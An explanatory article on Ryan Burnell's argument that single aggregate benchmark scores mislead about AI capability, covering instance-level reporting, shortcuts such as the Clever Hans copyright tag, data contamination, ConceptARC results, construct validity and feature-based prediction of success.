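# Ryan Burnell's argument that aggregate benchmark scores mislead about AI capability

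## Benchmark scores and Burnell's 2023 proposal

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover abilities such as recognising objects in photographs, answering questions about a text and playing games, and most public claims about how good an AI system has become are based on benchmark results. These results are usually reported as a single headline number. Ryan Burnell, a researcher who came to AI from cognitive psychology, argues that this practice leaves people knowing less about a system than they think. His best-known statement of the argument is a policy paper he led, published in *Science* in April 2023.

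### From test questions to a single score

For most benchmarks, developers train a system on some examples and test it on others. The University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI* (2023) gives the example of medical imaging, where the training examples might be X-ray scans on which people have marked the anomalies. The developers keep some scans back, remove the marks and check whether the system can find the anomalies. Each of those scans is an instance, which means a single test question, image or trial within a benchmark.

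Each instance in a benchmark gets a score. In a classification task, this is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In other tasks, it may be the time the system took, the quality of its output or the total reward it collected. Researchers then combine the scores into an aggregate score, one number that summarises results over many instances. This is usually the average, which for ones and zeros is the percentage of instances the system got right. If a benchmark has many tasks, researchers often average again across the tasks.

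An aggregate score can hide large differences between systems. Suppose a benchmark for spotting pedestrians holds 1,000 road photographs, 900 taken in clear weather and 100 in fog. System A is right on 882 of the clear photographs and 18 of the foggy ones, while System B is right on 810 and 90. Both get 900 right in total and score 90%. A is better in clear weather, at 98% against 90%, but in fog it is right only 18% of the time, while B is still right 90% of the time.

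Fog here is an instance feature, meaning a property of an instance that may affect success, or that should not affect it but does. Instance-level results record what a system answered on each instance and what score it got. Anyone who has these results and knows which photographs are foggy can quickly find the difference between A and B, which can't be found from the two 90% scores alone.

Performance is a system's result on a given test, while capability is what the system can do regardless of the mix of instances in the test. If the benchmark's designers dropped the foggy photographs, A's performance would rise from 90% to 98%, but its capability would not change.

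### Burnell and the *Science* paper

Burnell received a doctorate in psychology from the University of Waikato in New Zealand in 2021, according to his *Ryan Burnell CV*, and many of his earlier publications are about how people remember their own lives. He was a research associate at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2021 to 2023, according to the centre's profile *Ryan Burnell*. There he worked on RECOG-AI, a project on measuring the cognitive capabilities of AI systems, funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. He was affiliated with Cambridge when the *Science* paper came out. By July 2023 he was a Senior Research Associate at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He moved to Google DeepMind the same year, according to his CV, and signed a company post, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (March 2026), as a research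 scientist there.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) has sixteen authors, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute; the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum; Ellen Voorhees, who had retired from the US standards agency NIST; and several researchers at Google and DeepMind. Its arguments should therefore not be credited to Burnell alone. His own views are easier to identify in the plain-language summary he wrote under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Burnell, 2023) and in the interview he gave for VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* (2023).

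The first of the group's two complaints is that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will behave in a particular situation. This matters most where failures have serious consequences, and Burnell and colleagues cite autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Their lead example is a face classifier with 90% accuracy overall but a far higher error rate on darker-skinned women. They think the problem is getting worse, because broader systems need more varied benchmarks, and an average over more varied tasks is harder to interpret. Burnell told VentureBeat that averaging scores for general-purpose language models means "combining apples and oranges". His example was the bar exam. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, then its leading model, scored in the top 10% on a simulated exam, but gave no details of which questions it got wrong. Burnell said a lawyer might not want to trust the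 system if it failed on important or common legal tasks, and the reported result doesn't show whether it did.

The other complaint is that researchers rarely publish instance-level results, which would let outsiders examine more than the average score. Outsiders may want these results to check for bias against a minority, find bugs, or judge whether a system is safe in a specific setting. In robotics, they may want the full sequence of a system's actions to work out its strategy. Without these records, they must either trust the reported score or pay to run the test again, which gets more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow. Burnell adds in his summary that many companies were limiting access to their most advanced models, so even outsiders who can pay may be unable to rerun the test.

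The two complaints are separate, but each problem makes the other worse. A paper that reports only an average does limited harm if readers can easily get the full results.

### Where the 4% figure comes from

Burnell and colleagues base their claim that full results are rare on a single figure, that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report them. They attribute it to a "recent analysis", which is *State of the Art* (2018) by Gundersen and Kjensmo. These two computer scientists in Norway wanted to know whether AI researchers documented their work well enough for others to reproduce it.

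Gundersen and Kjensmo took 100 papers each from IJCAI 2013, IJCAI 2016, AAAI 2014 and AAAI 2016. They picked the papers at random, except for 50 from IJCAI 2013. For the 325 papers that reported empirical work, they answered a list of mostly yes-or-no questions about documentation. One question was whether the researchers had shared their results, meaning the output of the experiment, such as the classes a program assigned or the decisions it made, and not just an average in a table.

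The original paper shows only in a chart how many of the papers shared the AI program's output. *On Reproducible AI*, a follow-up article by Gundersen, Gil and Aha from the same year, gives the figure as 4%. About a third of the papers shared their test data, and 8% shared the source code of their method. Only one paper shared its training, validation and test data together with its results.

Four per cent of 325 is about 13 papers. Sampling error on a share that small is roughly two percentage points either way, so the finding that almost nobody published the outputs is solid enough for these conferences in these years. It is weaker evidence about the field that Burnell and his co-authors were addressing in 2023. The newest papers in the sample date from 2016, the year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the 4% figure doesn't show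 whether the practice later improved or got worse. The sample was also a cross-section of AI research, including work on planning and decision-making, and not a survey of benchmark papers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, still makes the same general complaint, describing such data as "rarely shared and analyzed".

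### Why researchers report averages anyway

Burnell and his colleagues acknowledge that an aggregate score gives readers a quick impression of a system and lets them compare it with a rival. Burnell made the same point to VentureBeat. Results from dozens of tasks, each with perhaps thousands of instances, are hard to interpret and harder to communicate, while reviewers and customers can take in an average quickly.

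Burnell and colleagues give convenience as only one reason researchers report aggregate scores. AI researchers compete to beat the best existing result, and leaderboards and contests reward those who do with prestige and sometimes money. A leaderboard needs a single number to rank each system. The big conferences also set strict length limits and short deadlines, which leave little space or time for a detailed breakdown. Most AI papers present a new algorithm and use experiments to support it, so experimental design and reporting have received less attention than in psychology or physics. In the University of Leeds' press release, Burnell called the outcome a "fixation on improving aggregate metrics".

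The data can also make it hard to break down results. Researchers commonly gather a very large dataset and split it at random into parts for training, tuning and testing. Datasets of that size are often poorly curated, and the instances lack the detailed labels that a breakdown would need. Relaxing a conference's page limit would not solve this problem, because researchers can't break down results by weather, for example, if nobody has recorded the weather in a set of road photographs.

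Researchers withhold instance-level results for mundane reasons. Cleaning, documenting and maintaining the files takes work that earns little credit. Many researchers also fear that someone else will find a flaw in their system or use their data to make the next discovery first. Sites such as GitHub and the Hugging Face Hub could host the files, but rarely do.

This explanation is plausible, and most people who have submitted a paper to an AI conference would recognise these pressures. But it is based on experience, and Burnell and his co-authors do not measure how much each pressure contributes, so it is hard to say which remedy would help most.

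### The four guidelines

The remedies that Burnell and colleagues propose take the form of four guidelines for researchers and organisations:

1. Report performance in detail wherever possible, with breakdowns by the features that researchers suspect, or have shown, to affect it. Explain any decision to aggregate, and describe the analyses used to explore performance.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, and vary the important features systematically from instance to instance. Label the instances so that others can carry out detailed analyses.
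3. Publish all recorded results for each system on each instance. Depending on the task, these might be success or failure, response time, reward, or a trace of what the system did. If the evaluation involved several runs or several splits of the data, ideally report each one separately.
4. Publish information about each test instance as well, including the correct labels and all the features that annotators recorded.

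In the pedestrian example, labelling the photographs by weather lets researchers report performance in fog separately. Publishing the answers with the labels lets others check for rain, dusk or children, which the original team may not have considered. The group thinks even unlabelled results are worth releasing, because other researchers can add their own labels if they have access to the test data. But if the benchmark has no foggy photographs, no breakdown will show how a system performs in fog, and a random split of the available data may not include any. The group therefore wants benchmarks to vary such features systematically. A 2022 paper led by Burnell develops a method for using these features to predict success.

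Burnell and his colleagues object to averages reported on their own, but they do not propose abolishing them. They ask for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" aggregate scores. In their first guideline, they ask researchers to explain how they aggregate results, which assumes that aggregation will continue. A developer who published an average, a breakdown by the relevant features and a file of instance-level results would satisfy the proposal in full.

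Burnell and his coauthors acknowledge that labelling instances is laborious and that choosing which features to label takes expertise. Breaking results down by feature also leaves fewer instances in each group, so chance affects the scores more. A system that is right 90% of the time in all weather will still get 16 or fewer out of 20 foggy photographs about 13% of the time by chance, and a researcher who tests enough features will eventually find an apparent weakness that does not exist. Burnell's group recommends using large and varied sets of instances, naming the important features in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons. How much of this is worth doing depends on how serious a failure would be. Some results will have to stay unpublished, for reasons of privacy or practicality, but the group thinks most can be released. They point to HELM, a language-model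 benchmark whose developers had already released instance-level results for a variety of models.

Following the fourth guideline can worsen contamination, which is the presence of test material in a system's training data. Test questions on a public website are easy to inspect, but they can also easily end up in the next training set. The *Science* paper does not discuss this problem. Burnell comes close to it in his summary, where he says that benchmarks were becoming obsolete faster and faster, partly because systems were outgrowing them and partly because of contamination.

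The group hopes that pressure from several sides will bring the changes about. Reviewers and editors could ask for breakdowns, conferences could loosen their space limits, and funders could require grant recipients to release their results. A citable identifier for each set of results would give researchers some credit for sharing. Most of these measures apply to academics. Mitchell acknowledged this limit in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2023), saying that new publication practices cannot do everything when so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested that regulatory approval, like that required for medical products, might be the next step. Burnell told VentureBeat that he also expected regulation to help, along with access for independent testers. He did not dispute companies' belief that secrecy protected their competitive edge, but he worried that it would also encourage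 them to hide failures and pick out the results that made their models look good.

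## How one score mixes difficulty, data artifacts and ability

An accuracy score is a weighted average. To see what goes into it, sort a benchmark's instances into types, such as easy and hard. For each type, multiply its share of the test by the system's success rate on it, then add the results:

score = (share of type 1 × success rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × success rate on type 2) + …

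An aggregate score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which the test's builders choose, and on the system's success rate at each level of difficulty. Unintended clues to the answers in the data can inflate those success rates. A reader who sees only the total score can't tell how much of it comes from the system's ability.

### The mix of easy and hard instances

Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, give the example of an AI agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of these, its score rises from 50% to 95.5% (1,050 of 1,100 trials), even though it is no better at navigating. It still succeeds in 50% of the original trials, but they now make up only 9% of the test.

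Changing the mix can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose System C passes 95% of easy instances and 20% of hard ones, while System D passes 80% and 50%. If 80% of the test is easy, C leads by 80% to 74%. If only 40% of it is easy, D leads by 62% to 50%. The two systems tie when two-thirds of the instances are easy. Each ranking is correct for its own mix. Someone whose work is mostly easy cases should choose C, but the leaderboard will rank C first only if the test has a similar mix.

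When two systems take the same test, changing the mix of easy and hard instances can reverse their ranking only if each system is better on one type. If two developers report scores from different tests, a system that is better on both types can still score lower. For example, a system that passes 90% of easy instances and 40% of hard ones scores 50% on a test that is four-fifths hard, while a weaker system, with rates of 85% and 30%, scores 74% on a test that is four-fifths easy.

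Two systems with equal scores can also differ in how predictable they are. *Not a Number* describes two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The first car's owner can leave it at home on foggy days, but the second car's owner has no similar way to make it safe.

Separate scores for easy and hard instances help, but each is still an average. D's 50% on hard instances would rise if the testers added more instances that barely qualified as hard. Burnell and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate how much difficulty a system can handle, which should not depend on how many instances the test has at each level of difficulty.

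### Groups and tasks inside the average

The face classifier in the *Science* paper comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They recorded each person's gender and skin type to calculate error rates for each combination.

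| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The system with 90% accuracy is Face++, so its error rate on darker-skinned women is 34.5%, as the *Science* paper reports. Burnell's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives 34.7%, which is IBM's figure.

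Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each system's errors. On a test with only light-skinned faces, Face++'s error rate would fall by about half without any change in the system. Burnell and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the classifier's accuracy would "skyrocket", since Face++ scored 95.3% on the lighter-skinned people in the benchmark.

The case also shows how much a breakdown depends on which features the analyst chooses. By skin type alone, Face++ was wrong on 16.5% of darker-skinned people. This figure averages 34.5% for women with 0.7% for men, so an analyst who looked only at skin type would have missed how bad the problem was and whom it affected. A gap between groups also doesn't establish its cause. Some of the African parliaments' photographs varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained the errors. Buolamwini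 and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African photographs, which were more consistent. Face++ was still wrong on 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in those photographs and on none of the lighter-skinned people.

Test builders also decide how much each task counts toward a combined score. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has more than 200 tasks, and its leaderboard averages across them, so a task about understanding sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning. With 200 equally weighted tasks, a model that went from 0% to 100% on either one would gain half a percentage point overall. Burnell and colleagues object that researchers seldom consider such choices carefully or explain them. Equal weights may still be a reasonable default when nobody knows what a model will be used for.

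Their breast-cancer example concerns whether two readers make the same errors. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared an AI system with six radiologists by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. The system beat all six radiologists and scored 11.5 percentage points above their average. Yet it missed some cancers that all six had found, and Burnell and colleagues note that the researchers could not easily explain why. The images in AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* also include a cancer that the system found and all six missed.

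A hospital needs this information to decide whether to use the system alongside a radiologist or in place of one. If each finds 90% of cancers, the two together could find anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how many cancers they both miss, which the hospital can't work out from their separate averages.

### Right answers from shortcuts and leaked questions

So far, a right answer has counted as evidence of the ability that the test is for. Sometimes it is not. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two image classifiers on a benchmark called PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image. On horses they scored almost the same, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. (The measure was average precision, which is high when a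 classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them.)

Bach and colleagues then traced each classifier's output back through its calculations to find which pixels had contributed most. The network's were on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's were in the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. On boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water, and they expected it to do much worse on boats out of the water.

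Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, tested this explanation by editing the pictures. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing it significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the network's. When the team added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The tag was a shortcut, an unintended pattern in the data that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested.

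Burnell and colleagues cite this case and conclude that the system had "not really learned to identify ships or horses". But the tag was on only a fifth of the horse pictures, so it can't account for the whole score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used the horse and rider in some pictures and wooden hurdles in others. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding added at the edges of the picture to make it square. The researchers missed this when they inspected the results by eye, and found it only with a program that grouped similar cases.

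A shortcut can hide a difference in ability. Suppose 200 of 1,000 horse pictures have a tag. One classifier ignores the tags and recognises 80% of the horses. Another recognises only 75% of horses without a tag, but it uses the tag to get every tagged picture right. It is right on 200 tagged pictures and 600 of the other 800, so it also scores 80%. On new pictures without tags, it would drop to 75%.

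Contamination has the same effect. A model that can solve only 60% of the questions on its own will score 80% if half of them leaked into its training data and it remembers the answers. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that one in ten test images in CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, had a duplicate in the training set, and that removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

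Instance-level results can help expose both problems. In the horse calculation, an analyst who knew which pictures had tags would find that the first classifier was right on 80% of both the tagged and untagged pictures, while the second was right on 100% of the tagged ones and 75% of the rest. Question dates can also help. Melanie Mitchell's *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) describes an analysis of GPT-4's results on a coding benchmark. The model did substantially better on problems published before its 2021 training cutoff than on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

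But such a breakdown requires someone to suspect the right feature, and nobody had noticed the horse tags. It can also mislead, because tagged pictures might be clearer and newer coding problems might be harder. Cutting out the tag removes this doubt because the rest of the picture stays the same. For the coding benchmark, testers would need fresh problems as hard as the old ones. And if every boat in a benchmark is on water, no analysis of the scores can show whether a model recognizes boats or water, so someone has to find pictures of boats on land. Burnell and colleagues call instance-level analyses "essential" for catching shortcuts, but in their own example the pixel tracing and the edited pictures revealed the shortcut.

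### Mitchell: whether a right answer shows understanding

Mitchell co-authored the *Science* paper, and her own research looks further into what a correct answer is evidence of. She argues in her column that a good exam result usually shows understanding in people, because they can't memorise vast collections of text related to the test, and someone who understands one question can usually answer another like it. Neither assumption is safe for AI systems. For example, a business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell asked it another question about the same concept in different words, its reply was incoherent.

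The failed question is a single anecdote about a model from 2023. Mitchell proposes a more systematic approach, following the cognitive scientist Michael Frank. She wants testers to give several variations of each question and to vary the underlying concept, as psychologists do when they study children. In 2022, Victor Odouard and Mitchell had already broken down results on a set of spatial puzzles by concept, as Burnell recommends. According to Burnell and colleagues, AI systems did much worse on puzzles about boundaries than on those about tops or bottoms.

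In a later study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, also examined the reasons behind the answers. They used ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three AI models for both the finished grid and the rule, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

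OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when the grids were presented as text, with numbers standing for colours. People who saw the grids as pictures solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and taking the second smallest. Its answer was right, but the rule depended on which number happened to stand for which colour.

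Scores could also understate the models' ability, because the models often gave the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid. When o3 received the puzzles as images, its accuracy fell to 29.2%, although it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 5.8% but gave the intended rule for 23.5%.

The gap between o3 and people (27% and 7%) is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Depending on what those rules were, people solved between 54% and 68% of all the puzzles in the intended way, while o3 solved at most about 55%. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as numbers. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it found its answer, although the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. All three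 models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe the best current systems.

Publishing which answers were right and wrong would not meet Mitchell's criticism, because a correct grid looks the same whichever rule produced it. Burnell and his co-authors also want developers to release traces of what a system did and to vary test instances systematically, which would come closer to meeting it. For example, a tester could change which number stands for which colour and see whether accuracy falls. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models had overfitted to the standard numbering in ARC, the better-known benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled.

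Even with such tests, Burnell and Mitchell would have different aims. Burnell mainly wants to predict where a system will succeed. If a model kept solving the puzzles however the testers renumbered or redrew them, its unusual rules would matter little for that purpose. Mitchell and her co-authors also want AI systems to use concepts that people share, so that the systems can explain their reasoning in terms people understand. The rule a model uses therefore matters to them even when its answer is right.

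### Raji: whether a benchmark can stand for general ability

Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned with what a benchmark leaves out. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and her colleagues argue that benchmarks presented as tests of general "language understanding" or "visual understanding" can't cover everything those terms include, just as no museum can hold everything in the world. Their objection concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

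One of their two main cases is GLUE, a popular set of English-language tasks. Its creators collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and file format. The remaining tasks do not systematically cover the skills needed to understand language. The other case is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. An analysis traced 45% of its images to the United States and only about 1% each to China and India.

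Any type of instance missing from the test counts for nothing in the weighted sum, and breaking down the score cannot show how a model performs on it. According to Raji and colleagues, a bigger benchmark will not solve this, because no finite dataset can cover an open-ended ability.

A small sample can represent something much larger if we know which population to sample from, as pollsters do, but nobody has a list of all the uses of language. Benchmark scores are better evidence for narrower claims. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reusing ImageNet and other popular test sets produced surprisingly little overfitting, so progress on these benchmarks tends to carry over to new data of the same kind. At the time, researchers had only recently begun to study in depth whether it also carries over to other tasks.

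Raji's 2021 paper argues from two case studies and does not measure how often benchmark scores fail to predict broader ability. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications critical of benchmarks and listed construct validity among the recurring problems. But they found those publications by following references to and from Raji's paper, so their agreement with Raji is not independent confirmation.

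Like Burnell, Raji and colleagues recommend breaking results down by group and analysing errors. They quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Averaging the two accuracies would hide this difference, just as BIG-bench's average hides the difference between sports and causal reasoning.

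Burnell and Raji differ more over what a test should be for. Burnell wants to measure abilities, such as navigation, that a system can use in many settings, while Raji wants benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known context. A robot navigation test that carefully varied distance and obstacles would suit Burnell's purpose, but by Raji's standard the testers should first find out where the robot will work and who will be around it.

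Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, extend this argument to AI systems after release. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects because trials can't anticipate them all, and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want similar monitoring for AI. They cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had accounted for how people interact with the system. In one of their examples, an AI system writes code that works, but users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would mark it all correct, and no breakdown of those results would reveal the problem. Developers would have to observe users, then add a test of how easy the code is to read.

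Better reporting would therefore meet only part of Raji's criticism. It would show readers what a benchmark covers, which would make exaggerated claims easier to challenge, but it would not make the benchmark suit the purpose it is used for. Tests that suit their purpose will probably cost more, and evaluation is already expensive. Weidinger and colleagues note that one run of HELM on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones.

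## Predicting success from the features of each test instance

As an alternative to the average, Burnell proposes labeling each instance with the features that make it harder or easier, then using those labels to predict where a system will succeed. Burnell and colleagues tried this on the results of a completed competition in *Not a Number*, a year before the *Science* paper.

### From competition results to a grid

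The competition was the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, in which AI agents moved around a simulated 3D arena looking for rewards. The organisers adapted almost all of its 300 tasks from experiments on animals. Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open space. They used simple tasks because most agents did too badly on the harder ones for a breakdown to be useful.

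The group first listed features that should affect success if the agents could navigate: the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They also listed two that should not matter: the reward's side (left or right) and its colour (green or yellow). Which features belong on which list depends on the ability being tested. For example, a self-driving car should be affected by the colour of a traffic light but not by the colour of an obstacle.

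Next, they measured how each feature correlated with success across all agents. The correlation was −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for the reward being behind the agent, −0.13 for the reward being small, −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for left or right. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.) The group expected this order, but even the strongest relationship is weak. Distant rewards were also more often behind the agent, with a correlation of 0.66, so it is hard to know which of the two caused a failure.

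The group then drew a grid for each agent, with reward size along one side and distance along the other. Each cell shows the agent's success rate on instances with that combination. To get a measure of capability, they averaged the cells, counting each one equally if it had at least one instance. Here is an invented agent's grid:

| | Near reward | Far reward |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 57 of 60 (95%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
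| Small reward | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

This agent succeeds on 83 of 100 instances, but its capability is the average of the four percentages, about 64%. If the testers add another 60 instances with large, nearby rewards and the agent again passes 57, its success rate rises to 87.5% while its capability stays the same.

The capability measure is still an average, and the five hardest instances count for a quarter of it, so one more success among them would add five percentage points. If the test had no small, distant rewards, that cell would drop out and capability would rise to 78%. Someone also has to choose the boundaries between cells. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that any single number loses information, and they make more use of the grids.

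Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse as they got smaller or further away. Sparklemotion's successes and failures had no clear pattern. The group suggests that Juohmaru, like the self-driving car that struggles only on foggy, winding roads, might be the better choice in practice.

But Sparklemotion was unpredictable only when its results were plotted by size and distance. It did much better with rewards on one side than on the other. (The better side is the left in the paper's main text but the right in the appendix.) Across all 68 agents, side had almost no correlation with success, perhaps because some agents favoured the left and others the right. A feature can look irrelevant on average and still explain much of what one agent does.

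### How much the features improved prediction

Burnell and colleagues then tested whether the features could predict individual results. They used 75% of the data to build each prediction method and kept the other 25% to check it.

| Basis for the prediction | Wrong predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Average success rate of all agents | 48.0% | 24.8% |
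| Each agent's own success rate | 33.6% | 17.6% |
| Agent's identity and three relevant features | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Agent's identity and all features | 19.7% | 14.8% |

The last two rows come from a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the reward far away?". The reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front or behind gave nearly all the improvement, and adding the other features reduced the error by less than one more point.

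The drop from 33.6% to 20.6% overstates how useful the features were. The numbers indicate that the method in the third row guessed at random in proportion to each agent's record. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, this method guesses "success" 70% of the time and is wrong on 42% of instances, while always guessing "success" would be wrong on only 30%. The published figures imply that this simpler rule would have been wrong between about 23% and 34% of the time over all agents, so the features may have reduced the error rate by as little as 2 percentage points or as much as 13. Mean squared error is a fairer comparison because it scores the predicted probability and not a guess. The three features cut it from 17.6% to 15.4%, about an eighth.

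The check was also easy, because all the data came from one competition with the same arena and the same range of rewards. The group did not test whether the predictions would hold in new conditions, where averages are supposed to fail. The decision tree also needs earlier results from the same agent, so it can't predict how a new agent will do.

Average success rate was nearly as good as capability for ranking the 68 agents, since the two measures had a correlation of 0.96. Burnell and colleagues expected this, and they point out that the measures would diverge if the mix of instances changed. The features are more useful for predicting whether a particular agent will succeed on a particular instance, such as one with a small reward at the far end of the arena.

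### Labels, small samples and interacting features

Labelling took little work because the competition's files recorded the size and position of every reward. For larger benchmarks without such records, Burnell and colleagues suggest automating the labelling or paying online workers to do it, but they did not try either.

Breaking a score down by feature leaves fewer instances in each group, so each group's score is less precise. If a system is right with probability p, the standard error of its score on n instances, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, that is about 1 percentage point on 1,000 instances and 6 points on 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% accuracy in one group and 80% in another, a tester needs about 200 instances in each. Ten features with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so testing 200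 instances of every combination would take about 200,000 instances. Spreading the 99 Animal-AI tasks over a five-by-five grid would leave only about four per cell.

A predictive model reduces this problem by using results from similar instances to estimate performance in cells with few or no results. For an agent called y.yang, the decision tree predicted nearly certain success in some empty cells but gave uncertain predictions for others, so the group could see where more testing would be most useful. These estimates depend on the assumption that performance changes smoothly from one cell to the next, which would fail if a system relied on a shortcut like the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

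Features can also interact. Burnell and colleagues give the example of rain that affects a car only if it is also foggy and traffic is heavy. A grid with two features can't show an interaction among three. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), which Burnell co-authored, presents a method that handles such interactions. The researchers specify in advance how abilities and features should combine, then infer the levels of ability that best explain an agent's results.

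The model for the Animal-AI tasks represents each agent by a navigation ability and a visual ability. It subtracts the difficulty due to distance and position from the agent's navigation ability, adjusts for any preference for left or right, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. It does the same for vision, using the size of the reward. It then multiplies the two numbers, because good vision can't make up for an inability to navigate. An agent with 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision would have a 45% chance of success, before an allowance for unexplained noise.

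This approach requires even more expertise than labelling, since a wrong assumption about how abilities combine will give wrong estimates of them. But it lets testers estimate an agent's abilities from that agent's results alone. Burden and colleagues also found that agents with better navigation tended to have better vision, although some in the middle of the range were noticeably stronger in one than the other.

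### Whether one number is enough

If abilities are strongly correlated across models, a single score loses much less information than Burnell suggests. Someone who knows that a model is good at mathematics can then expect it to be good at law and programming too, without measuring each separately.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* using factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence. The data are a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each task. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two tasks may depend on the same underlying ability. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of such abilities, called factors, that would account for the whole pattern of correlations.

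The group used results that HELM's developers had released for 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so models that did well on one task usually did well on others. Three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores, and the group named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, which could have been due to chance.

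Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor but lower on language modelling. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two openly available models, scored highest on language modelling but were mediocre on the other two factors.

This is evidence against a single ability, but not strong evidence. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, as the group acknowledge, and 29 language models is a small sample for this method. A second, Bayesian analysis that copes better with small samples found much the same three factors, but it used the same data. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. Some separation between language modelling and the other factors was also to be expected, because a model trained to follow instructions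 is no longer trained purely to predict text.

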